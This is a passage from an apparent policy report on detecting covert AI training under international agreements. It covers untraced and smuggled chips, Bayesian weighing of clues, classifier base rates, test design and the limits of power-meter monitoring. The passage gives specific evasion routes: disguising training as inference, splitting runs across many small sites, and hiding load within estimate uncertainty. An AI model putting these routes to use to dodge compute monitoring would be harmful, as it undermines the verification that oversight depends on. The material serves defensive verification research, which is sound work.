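The often-quoted total of 10,275 megawatts covers only the 101 facilities in the second row, although Koopmanschap and Barten give it for all 137. They average about 102 megawatts each, so the list consists largely of big sites, which tend to attract news coverage or belong to companies that publish accounts. The method would easily miss a small private mine. The EIA acknowledges that mining can run on anything from a single workstation to a huge data centre, and that miners often move to find cheaper electricity.

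The EIA's estimates of electricity use are too uncertain to show how much mining it missed. It estimated that the mines it knew about used about 70 terawatt-hours a year, assuming they ran at 80% of capacity. Its separate estimate for all US bitcoin mining, based on the University of Cambridge's model of worldwide use, was 25 to 91 terawatt-hours. If the true total was 91, the known mines accounted for about three-quarters of it, but any total below 70 would mean that the estimate for the known mines was too high.

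The EIA also found signs of mining in power-plant records. At five small plants where miners had moved in, total output rose sharply from 2021, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. A verifier could look for the same pattern at an AI site that generates its own electricity. However, the EIA already knew from news articles and company reports which plants to examine.

To get better data, the EIA obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a mandatory monthly survey of miners. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EIA withdrew the survey on March 1, 2024, as part of negotiations with mining companies that followed legal proceedings, and had not tried again by April 2026. In March 2026 the EIA announced three voluntary pilot studies of energy use in data centres, with plans for a mandatory survey later. A public agency with a legitimate reason to ask may therefore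 struggle to obtain basic facts even from businesses that operate openly.

China's experience suggests that a ban doesn't end mining quickly. The government banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 and many miners left, but some reportedly continued illegally. In Cambridge's data, China still had 21% of major bitcoin mining in December 2021.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Mining on a hijacked computer is a violation in itself because the owner never agreed to it, so a detector only has to recognise mining. AI training may be lawful or unlawful depending on its size, its purpose and whether the developer registered it, and none of these changes the electrical pattern. Even a perfect training detector would therefore need a register to compare its results with.

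People who run mining detectors also have better access. The owner of a hijacked computer is glad to install a sensor, and a utility wants to recover its money. With covert AI training, the operator usually owns the machines and has a strong reason to obstruct monitoring. If the operator also pays its electricity bill, the neighbourhood's meters balance, and the method described for Malaysia would not detect the training.

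Mining programs are also easier to study in advance. Gangwal and colleagues point out that a new currency has value only if other people accept and test its mining algorithm, so the algorithm becomes public and defenders have time to learn its signature. An AI developer can change its training program without anyone else's agreement. Xiao and colleagues could calculate mining's pulse rate from a GPU's specifications, but this generally can't be done for training, because its rhythm depends on the model, the batch size and the software. Training also pauses from time to time, while a miner can keep repeating its calculation for months.

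Analysts can estimate the bitcoin network's total computing power from its public records, even if they don't know where the machines are. AI training leaves no such public record, so a verifier has to estimate the total from chip production and sales, which show how much computing is possible but not how much takes place.

A miner's guesses are independent of one another, so the machines can be spread over hundreds of small buildings with ordinary internet connections and lose almost no output. Large AI training runs usually need fast links between their chips. This helps verifiers because it makes the scattered pattern found in Malaysia harder to copy, at least until training over slow connections works for leading models.

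The argument from profit applies best to companies that train models to make money. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. A 28% fall in output at the same power use would push the miner who pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour into a loss. A state that wanted a model for military or intelligence purposes would have no daily income to protect, and could buy more chips to make up for the lost speed.

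## Secret state projects and the combination of weak clues

A state can guard a hidden site and punish staff who talk, so a foreign verifier has to judge from several clues, none of which is conclusive on its own.

### Five clues and their lawful explanations

| Clue | Why it might point to a covert project | Lawful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips missing from sales records | They may be in an undeclared data centre | Small companies own them, or they are in storage |
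| Guarded construction | The state may be hiding what it is building | A military base or weapons laboratory |
| New power supply | A large cluster needs a lot of electricity | A factory or a declared data centre |
| Researchers who stop publishing | They may have joined a secret project | They work for a company that keeps its research confidential, or have retired |
| An informant's report | An insider may have seen the project | The informant is mistaken, has a grudge or wants a reward |

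In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar gap in publication would be a weaker clue to a secret AI project because leading AI companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that five included protections for whistleblowers but only two would monitor where researchers work.

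### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. That leaves about 4.5 million. Chinese customers have 1.12 million of these, and the remaining 3.36 million belong partly to small companies that can be identified and partly to owners nobody has named. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

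These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses that unit, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The totals also match. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is 14.3 million out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI puts the cloud company CoreWeave at about 852,000 H100-equivalents and the developer xAI at about 550,000. Together they make up the 15.7 million:

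| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 |
| All others | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

Counting in H100-equivalents can overstate how many chips a state has to hide, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, equal about 250,000 H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be as few as 400,000 chips.

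A verifier who knows who owns the chips also has to find out where they are and who uses them. Epoch AI treats all Chinese customers as one group, so an investigator interested in China would have to locate those 1.12 million chips as well. Any government might also take over chips that a company in its territory bought lawfully.

Most of the 3.36 million probably have ordinary owners. Dozens of smaller cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips. Government-backed programmes to build national AI capacity, which overlap with those companies, accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. The carmaker Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents.

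Delays between sale and use create another innocent gap between the number of chips sold and the number running. Epoch AI estimates that, if installation takes three to six months, only 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. A verifier who compared the two totals would find 4 to 8 million missing, several times the number that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained.

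The totals are also a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If about 4 million H100-equivalents were sold in the last quarter of 2025, that growth would bring the total to roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. The same untraceable share would then be about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling into China shows that chips can disappear from official records in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock.

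Public allegations of chip diversion cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

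To estimate the total, Epoch AI has to assume what share of smuggling comes to light:

total smuggled = amount detected / share detected

If investigators have detected 300,000, the total is 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% but 3 million at 10%. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a footnote. After discounting allegations that may be false or exaggerated, its median estimate of the total is 530,000.

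Multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each sells gives a separate estimate of 700,000 chips. The agreement between the two estimates is only rough support, because their ranges are wide (180,000 to 1.6 million and 230,000 to 2.3 million) and they share some evidence. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

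Customs records also show a gap that Epoch AI calls consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country. Megaspeed's data centres are also in Malaysia, so the gap may include chips already on the list of allegations.

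A smuggled chip isn't necessarily part of a secret state project. Reselling these chips is legal within China, and journalists found dozens of dealers offering them openly. A broker arranged one $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its total for Chinese customers, so they are probably among the 3.36 million with other owners and would make up about a fifth of that group. The smuggling shows that a state could collect several hundred thousand H100-equivalents outside official channels, but it does not show that any state has done so.

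### How clues combine

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a clue:

likelihood ratio = probability of the clue if there is a covert project / probability of the clue if there is none

A ratio of 1 means the clue is useless, and a ratio below 1 counts against a project. To combine clues, the verifier starts from the prior odds, its estimate before seeing them, and multiplies by each ratio:

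final odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

Suppose that the verifier begins with a 10% probability that a certain state has a covert project, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then learns three things:

- The state is building a guarded site. This would happen in 60% of cases with a covert project and 20% of cases without one, a ratio of 3.
- The area is getting a new power supply. The probabilities are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4.
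- Several AI researchers have stopped publishing. The probabilities are 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2.

The final odds are 1/9 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24/9, or a probability of 73%.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the clues are independent both when there is a covert project and when there isn't. Guards and a new power supply probably aren't independent, because a secret military site would need both. If they were independent, they would appear together in only 4% of innocent cases (20% × 20%). If military sites raise this to 12%, and the figure for covert projects stays at 48% (60% × 80%), the pair has a likelihood ratio of 48/12 = 4 instead of 12.

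| | Independent clues | Shared innocent cause |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| Guards and power supply together | × 12 | × 4 |
| Researchers who stop publishing | × 2 | × 2 |
| Final odds | 24 to 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Probability of a covert project | 73% | 47% |

More clues of the same kind would help little. A military base would also explain restricted airspace and a dedicated access road. The verifier needs a clue that a military base wouldn't produce, such as a delivery of AI servers or far more cooling than a base could use. One such clue with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability from 47% back to 73%.

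An inspection would provide much stronger evidence, but a state with a real military secret has a lawful reason to refuse one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear agreements can. States would then have to agree in advance on how inspectors may enter military sites without learning unrelated secrets.

### What silence from informants means

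Suppose an insider would report a covert project 60% of the time, and the verifier would receive a false report 5% of the time if there were none. A report then has a ratio of 60/5 = 12, as much as the guards and the power supply together would have if they were independent. The ratio for silence is:

(1 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.42

If nobody reported a secret project, its probability would fall from 47% to 27%. But if the state controls its staff so tightly that the chance of a genuine report is only 10%, the ratio is 0.90/0.95 = 0.95, and the probability falls only to 46%. A verifier should therefore treat silence as evidence against a secret project only where staff could have reported one.

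Having more insiders makes a leak more likely, just as testing more chips or records makes a verifier more likely to find a violation. If each insider has a 0.1% probability of reporting the project, the chance that all of them stay silent is 90% with 100 insiders but only 37% with 1,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This assumes that they decide independently. In practice, a state would choose loyal people and could frighten all of them at once, so the true chance of silence is probably higher.

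Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Three depend on technology, and the others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These last three need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of each as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but their evidence is hard for outsiders to check.

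Silence from all three can also have one cause, since a single capable security service could screen the staff, coach them for interviews and catch foreign spies. If the three silences were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.42, together they would lower the probability from 47% to 6%. If together they provided no more evidence than one, they would lower it only to 27%.

### How large a hidden project might be

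The most specific public estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres. The group estimates that if China began a year before the agreement and worked competently, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

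The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance of later detection. The scenario assumes about 500,000 for its covert project, or 0.25% of the world total. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, gives a higher figure of 1.5% for what might stay hidden, because the group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips.

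According to the essay, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Lawful projects would use about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research, giving them 200 times as much computing power for it as the hidden project. The hidden project could weaken this advantage by copying published algorithms, so the scenario restricts new algorithms and has lawful developers improve their models mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy.

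Half a million H100-equivalents are a small share of the world's computing power, but at 40% of peak speed they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. A project of this size would be too small to overtake the rest of the world quickly, but it could easily break a limit on training. It would matter more under an agreement that shut down most lawful AI development, because it would have less competition.

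The project's ten-year length helps the verifier, because the project has to stay secret throughout. If the risk of exposure were 15% a year, the project would have a 20% chance of staying secret for ten years. At 5% a year, the chance would be 60%. The AI Futures Project thinks detection of a project this size is very likely, but it is more confident that lie detectors and better monitoring will settle the question by 2040, although that technology doesn't yet exist in a reliable form.

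### One large site or many small ones

Large buildings are easier to recognise than small ones, so a state would have a reason to spread its chips across several smaller sites. The table shows how many sites it would need for 500,000 H100-equivalents, assuming each chip draws about one kilowatt.

| H100-equivalents per site | Number of sites | Power per site |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 5 | 100 MW |
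| 10,000 | 50 | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1 MW |
| 16 | 31,250 | About 20 kW |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team has studied the smallest size in the table, which is the registration limit in its proposed agreement. The original version of the agreement counted chips in different buildings as one cluster if they worked together or if the links between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second. This rule forbade training across many unregistered sites, but inspectors who found one site would have had trouble proving that it belonged to a network.

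The speed limit alone offered little protection. A link of 25 gigabits a second can carry a terabyte in a little over five minutes, and the experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss suggest that some training methods might need to exchange that much only about once an hour. MIRI built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks, and as a result added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster, the total in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and forces an evader to use five times as many sites. Both estimates depend on how well small experiments predict training runs that nobody has attempted.

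MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. Governments would already have located most chips when the agreement began, technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and an inspection of one site might turn up evidence of the others. The argument about technicians is strong because even if each one looked after ten sites, 31,250 sites would need more than 3,000 people. If each had a 0.1% chance of reporting the network, there would be about a 4% chance that nobody reported it.

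The argument is weaker for the middle rows of the table. Fifty sites with 20 staff each would involve 1,000 people, and on the same assumptions there is a 37% chance that all of them would stay silent. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a state might find this size the best compromise between the risk that buildings are noticed and the risk that staff talk. It would still need either a way to train across 50 sites or separate work for each site.

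A state could also put the chips in army bases, universities and government offices that already have guards and cleared technicians. MIRI's protection for whistleblowers would mean little to a technician whose family lives under that government. The first safeguard, locating nearly all chips at the start, therefore matters most, but it depends on the sales records, which fail to account for a million or more H100-equivalents. Once an agreement was in force, new chips would be easier to track, so a hidden project would have to rely mostly on the chips it already had.

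### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq's secret uranium programme shows how a search can fail when it concentrates on the expected technology. A uranium bomb needs a high share of the rare isotope uranium-235. In the 1980s, Iraq tried to obtain it by electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a curve whose radius is about 0.6% smaller, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States used this method to help make the Hiroshima bomb but soon abandoned it because it used so much electricity and labour.

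Western intelligence agencies largely missed Iraq's programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. The usual explanation is that they expected a modern state to use gas centrifuges, so they watched for purchases of centrifuge parts. Iraq instead used an older method that was largely public knowledge, and it could make much of the equipment itself. Later accounts by inspectors add that the main plant, at Tarmiya, had neither its own security fence nor an obvious large power supply, both of which analysts would have looked for in images. The plant stood inside a guarded military zone and received its electricity through a buried cable.

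A simple calculation reproduces the error. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 10% for a centrifuge programme, 10% for an electromagnetic programme, and 80% for no programme. A search that would reveal a centrifuge programme 80% of the time, but could never reveal an electromagnetic one, finds nothing. The probability of a centrifuge programme falls to about 2%, while that of an electromagnetic programme rises slightly, to 11%. The total probability of a secret programme is therefore 13%, but an analyst who had never considered the older electromagnetic method would report 2%.

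A verifier who looks for one enormous building full of Nvidia chips could make the same mistake. The search might miss a project that used Huawei chips, occupied 50 medium-sized sites or improved an existing model instead of training a new one. Before taking reassurance from a search that found nothing, the verifier would have to work out what its instruments would have recorded from each of these projects.

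A defector and inspections on the ground exposed the Iraqi programme. In June 1991, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July. But Iraq had let the inspectors in only because it had lost a war and the ceasefire terms required it.

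## What test results imply for monitoring in practice

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a chip classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of other windows, so one flag has a likelihood ratio of about 32. That is stronger evidence than any single clue to a secret state project in the earlier examples, but covert training may be so rare that most flags are still false.

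Suppose that a fleet of 100,000 GPUs is declared for inference and other work, and that 100 of them are secretly training a model. The verifier checks one 30-second window from each GPU:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covert training | 98.9 | 1.1 | 100 |
| Lawful work | 3,056.9 | 96,843.1 | 99,900 |
| All GPUs | 3,155.8 | 96,844.2 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 3.1%. In the study's own test it was 97.4% with the same error rates, because about 54% of the test windows showed training. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a verifier who acted on every flag would face about 8.8 million false flags a day.

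The classifier's probability for each window needs the same correction. Rahman and Tajdari weighted the classes equally when they trained it, so an output of 99% means the odds of training are 99 to 1 if training and other work are equally common. If only one GPU in 1,000 is training, the odds fall to 99 to 999, or a probability of 9%.

Computer security researchers identified this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) describes a small network that writes a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins. A detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of them would still have 58% precision. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that caught all of them would have only about 2% precision.

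Axelsson also cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm once half its warnings are false. A true flag among 3,000 false ones would probably get little attention.

### What repetition adds

A verifier can wait for more than one flag. If errors in different windows were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply, so two flags from the same GPU would raise the probability of covert training from 0.1% to 51%, and three would raise it to 97%.

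A more forgiving rule would report a GPU when at least 10 of 20 windows, or ten minutes of readings, look like training. With independent errors, the chance of reporting a lawful GPU is:

Σ C(20, k) × 0.0306ᵏ × 0.9694²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20 ≈ 10⁻¹⁰

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k windows out of 20. If the rule ran around the clock on the whole fleet, it would cause one false alarm about every two years and almost never miss a covert GPU.

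Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A program that summarises documents in large batches may look like training in one window and again in the next because it is still doing the same work. The military base example had the same problem, since one innocent cause explained both the guards and the power supply. The table shows four ways lawful GPUs could produce the same average false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

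| How the errors are distributed | False flags from one window | False flags under the 10-in-20 rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| All lawful GPUs, each in 3.06% of windows | 3,057 | 0.00001 |
| 10% of lawful GPUs, each in 30.6% of windows | 3,057 | About 540 |
| 3.4% of lawful GPUs, each in 90% of windows | 3,057 | About 3,400 |
| 3.06% of lawful GPUs, in every window | 3,057 | 3,057 |

Repeating the reading does not help in the last case. It makes the results slightly worse in the third, because the rule then also flags the GPUs that a single reading would have missed by luck.

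The published scores don't show which row is closest to the truth. They come from 26,496 windows but only 1,396 runs, about 19 windows per run, and neighbouring windows share half their readings. The error rates imply that about 12,300 windows showed lawful work and that the classifier misread roughly 380 of them. Those errors could be scattered across many runs, or they could come from 20 runs that the classifier misread from start to finish. Two of the study's 56 lawful workloads could account for those 20 runs.

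Missed detections probably cluster too. The 100 covert GPUs are likely training one model under one disguise, so the classifier may flag all of them or none. In that case, a detection rate of 98.9% means about one operator in 90 escapes detection entirely. That rate is an average over mostly familiar disguises, and an operator using an unfamiliar one could be much more likely to escape.

### Counting jobs instead of windows

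Suppose the fleet runs 1,000 jobs on 100 GPUs each, and one job is covert. If the classifier misreads every GPU in 3.06% of the lawful jobs, it flags about 31 of them as well as the covert one. Precision is still about 3%, but the verifier has 32 jobs to investigate instead of 3,156 GPUs, and could reasonably ask for records or a rerun of each job.

To do this, the verifier has to know which GPUs are working together. A cloud provider can usually tell from its billing records, but an outside inspector with a probe on each chip can't. Axelsson called this the unit-of-analysis problem and avoided it in his example by treating ten log entries as one event.

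Counting jobs also lets inspectors learn from false alarms. Once they find that a flagged job is a weather simulation, they can recognise similar jobs later. They would still have to check some of those jobs at random, because an evader could otherwise avoid inspection by imitating them.

Test results should state how many lawful jobs and how many kinds of work the classifier mislabeled, and how often it repeated the error on the same workload. A false-alarm rate of 3.06% could come from two workloads, whose errors the developers could study and correct, or from occasional errors across all workloads, which repeated readings would remove.

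### How much a perfect score proves

Even a test without a single false alarm leaves room for many in use. Gargiulo and Kulp made 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work. If a detector flagged none of 420 independent recordings, the highest false-alarm rate compatible with that result, at the 95% level, would be:

highest plausible false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/420) ≈ 0.7%

In the fleet of 100,000, that is about 710 lawful GPUs flagged at a time.

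The recordings were not 420 different jobs, however. They covered 17 language models running inference and 25 other workloads, with ten recordings of each. If recordings of one workload tend to succeed or fail together, each additional recording tells the verifier less. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of recordings:

effective number = 420 / (1 + 9c)

The 9 is the number of repeats after the first, and c is the correlation between results for the same workload, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same).

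| Correlation c | Effective number of recordings | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 420 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 221 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 76 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 42 | 6.9% |

For inference alone, if repeats of each of the 17 models were perfectly correlated, the rate could still be as high as 16%. Even these limits assume that the tested workloads are a random sample of what customers run. Gargiulo and Kulp chose their workloads for an experiment, and a data centre may run many kinds of work that are harder to classify.

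If a test produces no false alarms, the highest plausible false-alarm rate is roughly three divided by the number of independent cases. In the example fleet, the rate must be about 0.1% for a flag to have an even chance of being right. Showing a rate that low would take about 3,000 distinct lawful jobs without a false alarm, and the two experiments had 56 and 42.

A laboratory would struggle to create so many jobs, but a large cloud provider already runs that many. It could run the classifier silently for a few months and count the flags. Since covert training is rare, nearly all the flags would be false, so the share of jobs flagged would be a good estimate of the false-alarm rate even if nobody checked them. In the example fleet, the classifier flags 3.16% of GPUs, and the actual false-alarm rate is 3.06%. This method can't measure the detection rate, because that requires jobs the testers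 know are covert.

### Designing a better test

Tests that overstate performance are common in research on security classifiers. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* and found at least three of ten common mistakes in each. A later review, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), lists neglect of base rates, testing only in a laboratory and unrealistic assumptions about the attacker among these ten mistakes.

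Another is data snooping, in which a classifier benefits during development from information that it wouldn't have in use. How far a test avoids this depends on what the testers keep out of the training data:

| Kept out of the training data | What the score then measures |
|---|---|
| Some runs of each workload | Recognition of a familiar job when it runs again |
| Whole workloads | Performance on a new customer's job |
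| Whole GPU models | Performance on new hardware |
| Whole classes of disguise | Performance against an evader with a new method |
| Everything recorded after a certain date | Performance after chips and software have changed |

Rahman and Tajdari's headline accuracy comes from the first kind of test, although they also ran the next three. The last kind matters because AI software changes quickly. Arp and colleagues cite several studies which found that mixing old and new samples made malware detectors look better than they were. A demanding test would combine these conditions, since an evader may well use a new model, a new disguise and new software at once.

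Keeping test data separate doesn't help if the whole collection has the same accidental pattern. In an example from Arp and colleagues, most of the attacks in some network data come from one region, and the classifier learns to recognise that region's internet addresses. The equivalent in AI monitoring would be a collection where all the training jobs used larger models than the inference jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp guarded against this by running training and inference with the same models, batch sizes and text lengths.

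Testers should choose the lawful jobs in a test at least as carefully as the disguised ones. Axelsson discusses a large US military evaluation in which detection rates fell sharply for unfamiliar attacks while false alarms didn't rise. He suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 disguised jobs and 420 lawful ones, but if false alarms are a fleet's main problem, most of the test jobs should be lawful. They should include the hardest look-alikes, such as busy chatbot services, large-batch document processing and complete scientific simulations.

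Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, gave a more basic reason why classifiers that do well in the laboratory often disappoint in network security. Machine learning is good at finding more examples of what it has already seen, but a security monitor has to recognise new attacks. They also warned that when a monitor reports unusual activity, an analyst still has to work out whether it is harmful. This is a serious objection to one-class detectors, because new lawful software is also unfamiliar to them. Detecting AI training is a narrower task, closer to the kind they thought suited to machine learning.

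Tests also need an evader who adapts. The evader should receive the finished detector and have time to study it before trying to defeat it, and the score should be the detection rate before the detector is retrained. Rahman and Tajdari ran one such round and call for more, to find out whether detectors gradually become harder to defeat or whether an evader with full knowledge always wins.

A detection rate means little unless we also know how much the disguise slows training. One way to combine the two is to multiply the share of normal training speed that the disguise preserves by the chance of escaping detection. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the disguises that trained all of a model's parameters kept at most 72% of normal speed, and the hardened classifier missed at most 1% of the recordings, so the product is at most 0.7%. For LoRA mixed with inference, the figures most favourable to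 the evader are 66% of normal speed and a 52% chance of escape without the added rule, which gives a product of 34%. These results apply to single recordings, and further recordings would reduce the 34% unless the same models escaped every time.

Finally, the testers should set the alarm threshold on data they don't use for the final score. Arp and colleagues point out that a threshold chosen from test results may not give the same error rates in real traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule is a small-scale example, because its false alarms rose on recordings they hadn't used to set its threshold.

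### When longer observation doesn't help

If a verifier has only a power meter for the whole site and an estimate of how much power the declared work should use, measuring for longer will average out random fluctuations but won't correct an error in the estimate.

Radio engineers have studied the same difficulty. To check whether a channel is free, a receiver can measure the channel's total power and compare it with the expected noise. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, showed that if the noise isn't known exactly, a receiver can't reliably detect signals below a certain strength, however long it measures. They called this limit an SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same limit to recordings of brain activity.

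Applying it to AI data centres is an extrapolation, because Tandra and Sahai wrote about radio. Let B be the verifier's estimate of the lawful load, and suppose that the true load lies somewhere between B/r and rB. An honest site may then draw as much as rB. A site with a hidden load H may draw as little as B/r + H. The verifier can be sure of telling them apart only if the second figure is larger than the first:

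B/r + H > rB, so H/B > r − 1/r

If the estimate is 100 megawatts and r is 1.05, a site with no hidden computing may draw between 95.2 and 105 megawatts. A meter that shows 103 megawatts for a whole year could therefore be measuring 103 megawatts of legitimate load, or 95.2 megawatts of legitimate load and 7.8 megawatts of hidden load. The next table assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling, and chips that run at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

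| r | Largest hidden load that can escape, as a share of B | Hidden load at a 100 MW site | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 2.0% | 2.0 MW | 4 years |
| 1.02 | 4.0% | 4.0 MW | 2 years |
| 1.05 | 9.8% | 9.8 MW | 295 days |
| 1.10 | 19.1% | 19.1 MW | 152 days |

A hidden load just above the limit can be detected, but only slowly, because the number of readings needed is roughly proportional to 1 / (H/B − r + 1/r)². When r is 1.05, detecting a hidden load of 11% of B takes about 68 times as many readings as detecting one of 20%.

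Simulations of radio receivers show the same behaviour. In *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008), a receiver given the exact noise level detected more signals as it took more samples. When the noise level was uncertain, taking more samples hardly changed its detection rate, and its false-alarm rate far exceeded the 10% target.

The limit describes what a verifier can guarantee in the worst case. If large errors in the estimate are less likely than small ones, a reading near the top of the honest range is still some evidence of hidden work. An operator can raise the limit by choosing lawful work with unpredictable power use. The twofold range in energy per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured corresponds to an r of about 1.41 and a limit of 70%. A verifier could respond by requiring declared work to be predictable, or by counting the whole uncertainty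 against the operator's permitted computing.

### Measurements that avoid the limit

Repeating some of the declared work under controlled conditions can reduce r, which lowers the limit but doesn't remove it. A verifier can avoid the limit only by measuring something that doesn't depend on the total load.

One possibility is to compare several meters. Take two racks whose power readings fluctuate by the same amount, with variance v and correlation c. The strength of their shared movement is v(1 + c), and the strength of their opposing movement is v(1 − c). Mathematicians call these two numbers the eigenvalues of the readings' covariance matrix. Their ratio is:

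(1 + c) / (1 − c)

The variance cancels out of the ratio, so the verifier doesn't need to know how much the lawful load fluctuates. The ratio should be near 1 over short periods for racks that serve separate users, and higher for racks that train one model together. In the radio simulations, methods based on eigenvalues nearly met the false-alarm target and improved with more samples.

Eigenvalue-based tests also have a limit. Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016) proved in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* that one such test cannot detect signals below a certain strength, however much data it collects, when the receiver is unsure how strongly the noise samples are correlated with one another. Activity on two lawful racks can be correlated too, for example when one customer's inference job runs on both. If the correlation from lawful work could be anything up to 0.1, the verifier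 would have to accept eigenvalue ratios up to 1.22 as innocent, and would miss a covert run that kept the ratio within that range.

The most robust measurements are of things that stay at exactly zero during lawful activity. Inference doesn't change a model's parameters, so any change in a supposedly fixed model is suspicious, however much power the site uses. Any data on a cable that the declared work has no reason to use is suspicious too. Such checks need far more access than a power meter at the fence, and they cover only that model or cable. Random sampling of logs also avoids the limit, because the chance of finding a false record keeps rising with the number of samples.

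### Stating the smallest run a monitor can detect

A government needs to know how large a violation could go unnoticed, which accuracy on a test set doesn't measure. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a better model. Specialists describe its seismic performance by the smallest event it detects reliably, usually the magnitude at which at least three stations have a 90% chance of recording the event. Maps show how this threshold varies by region. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, which produce a magnitude of roughly 4 to 4.5 depending on the rock.

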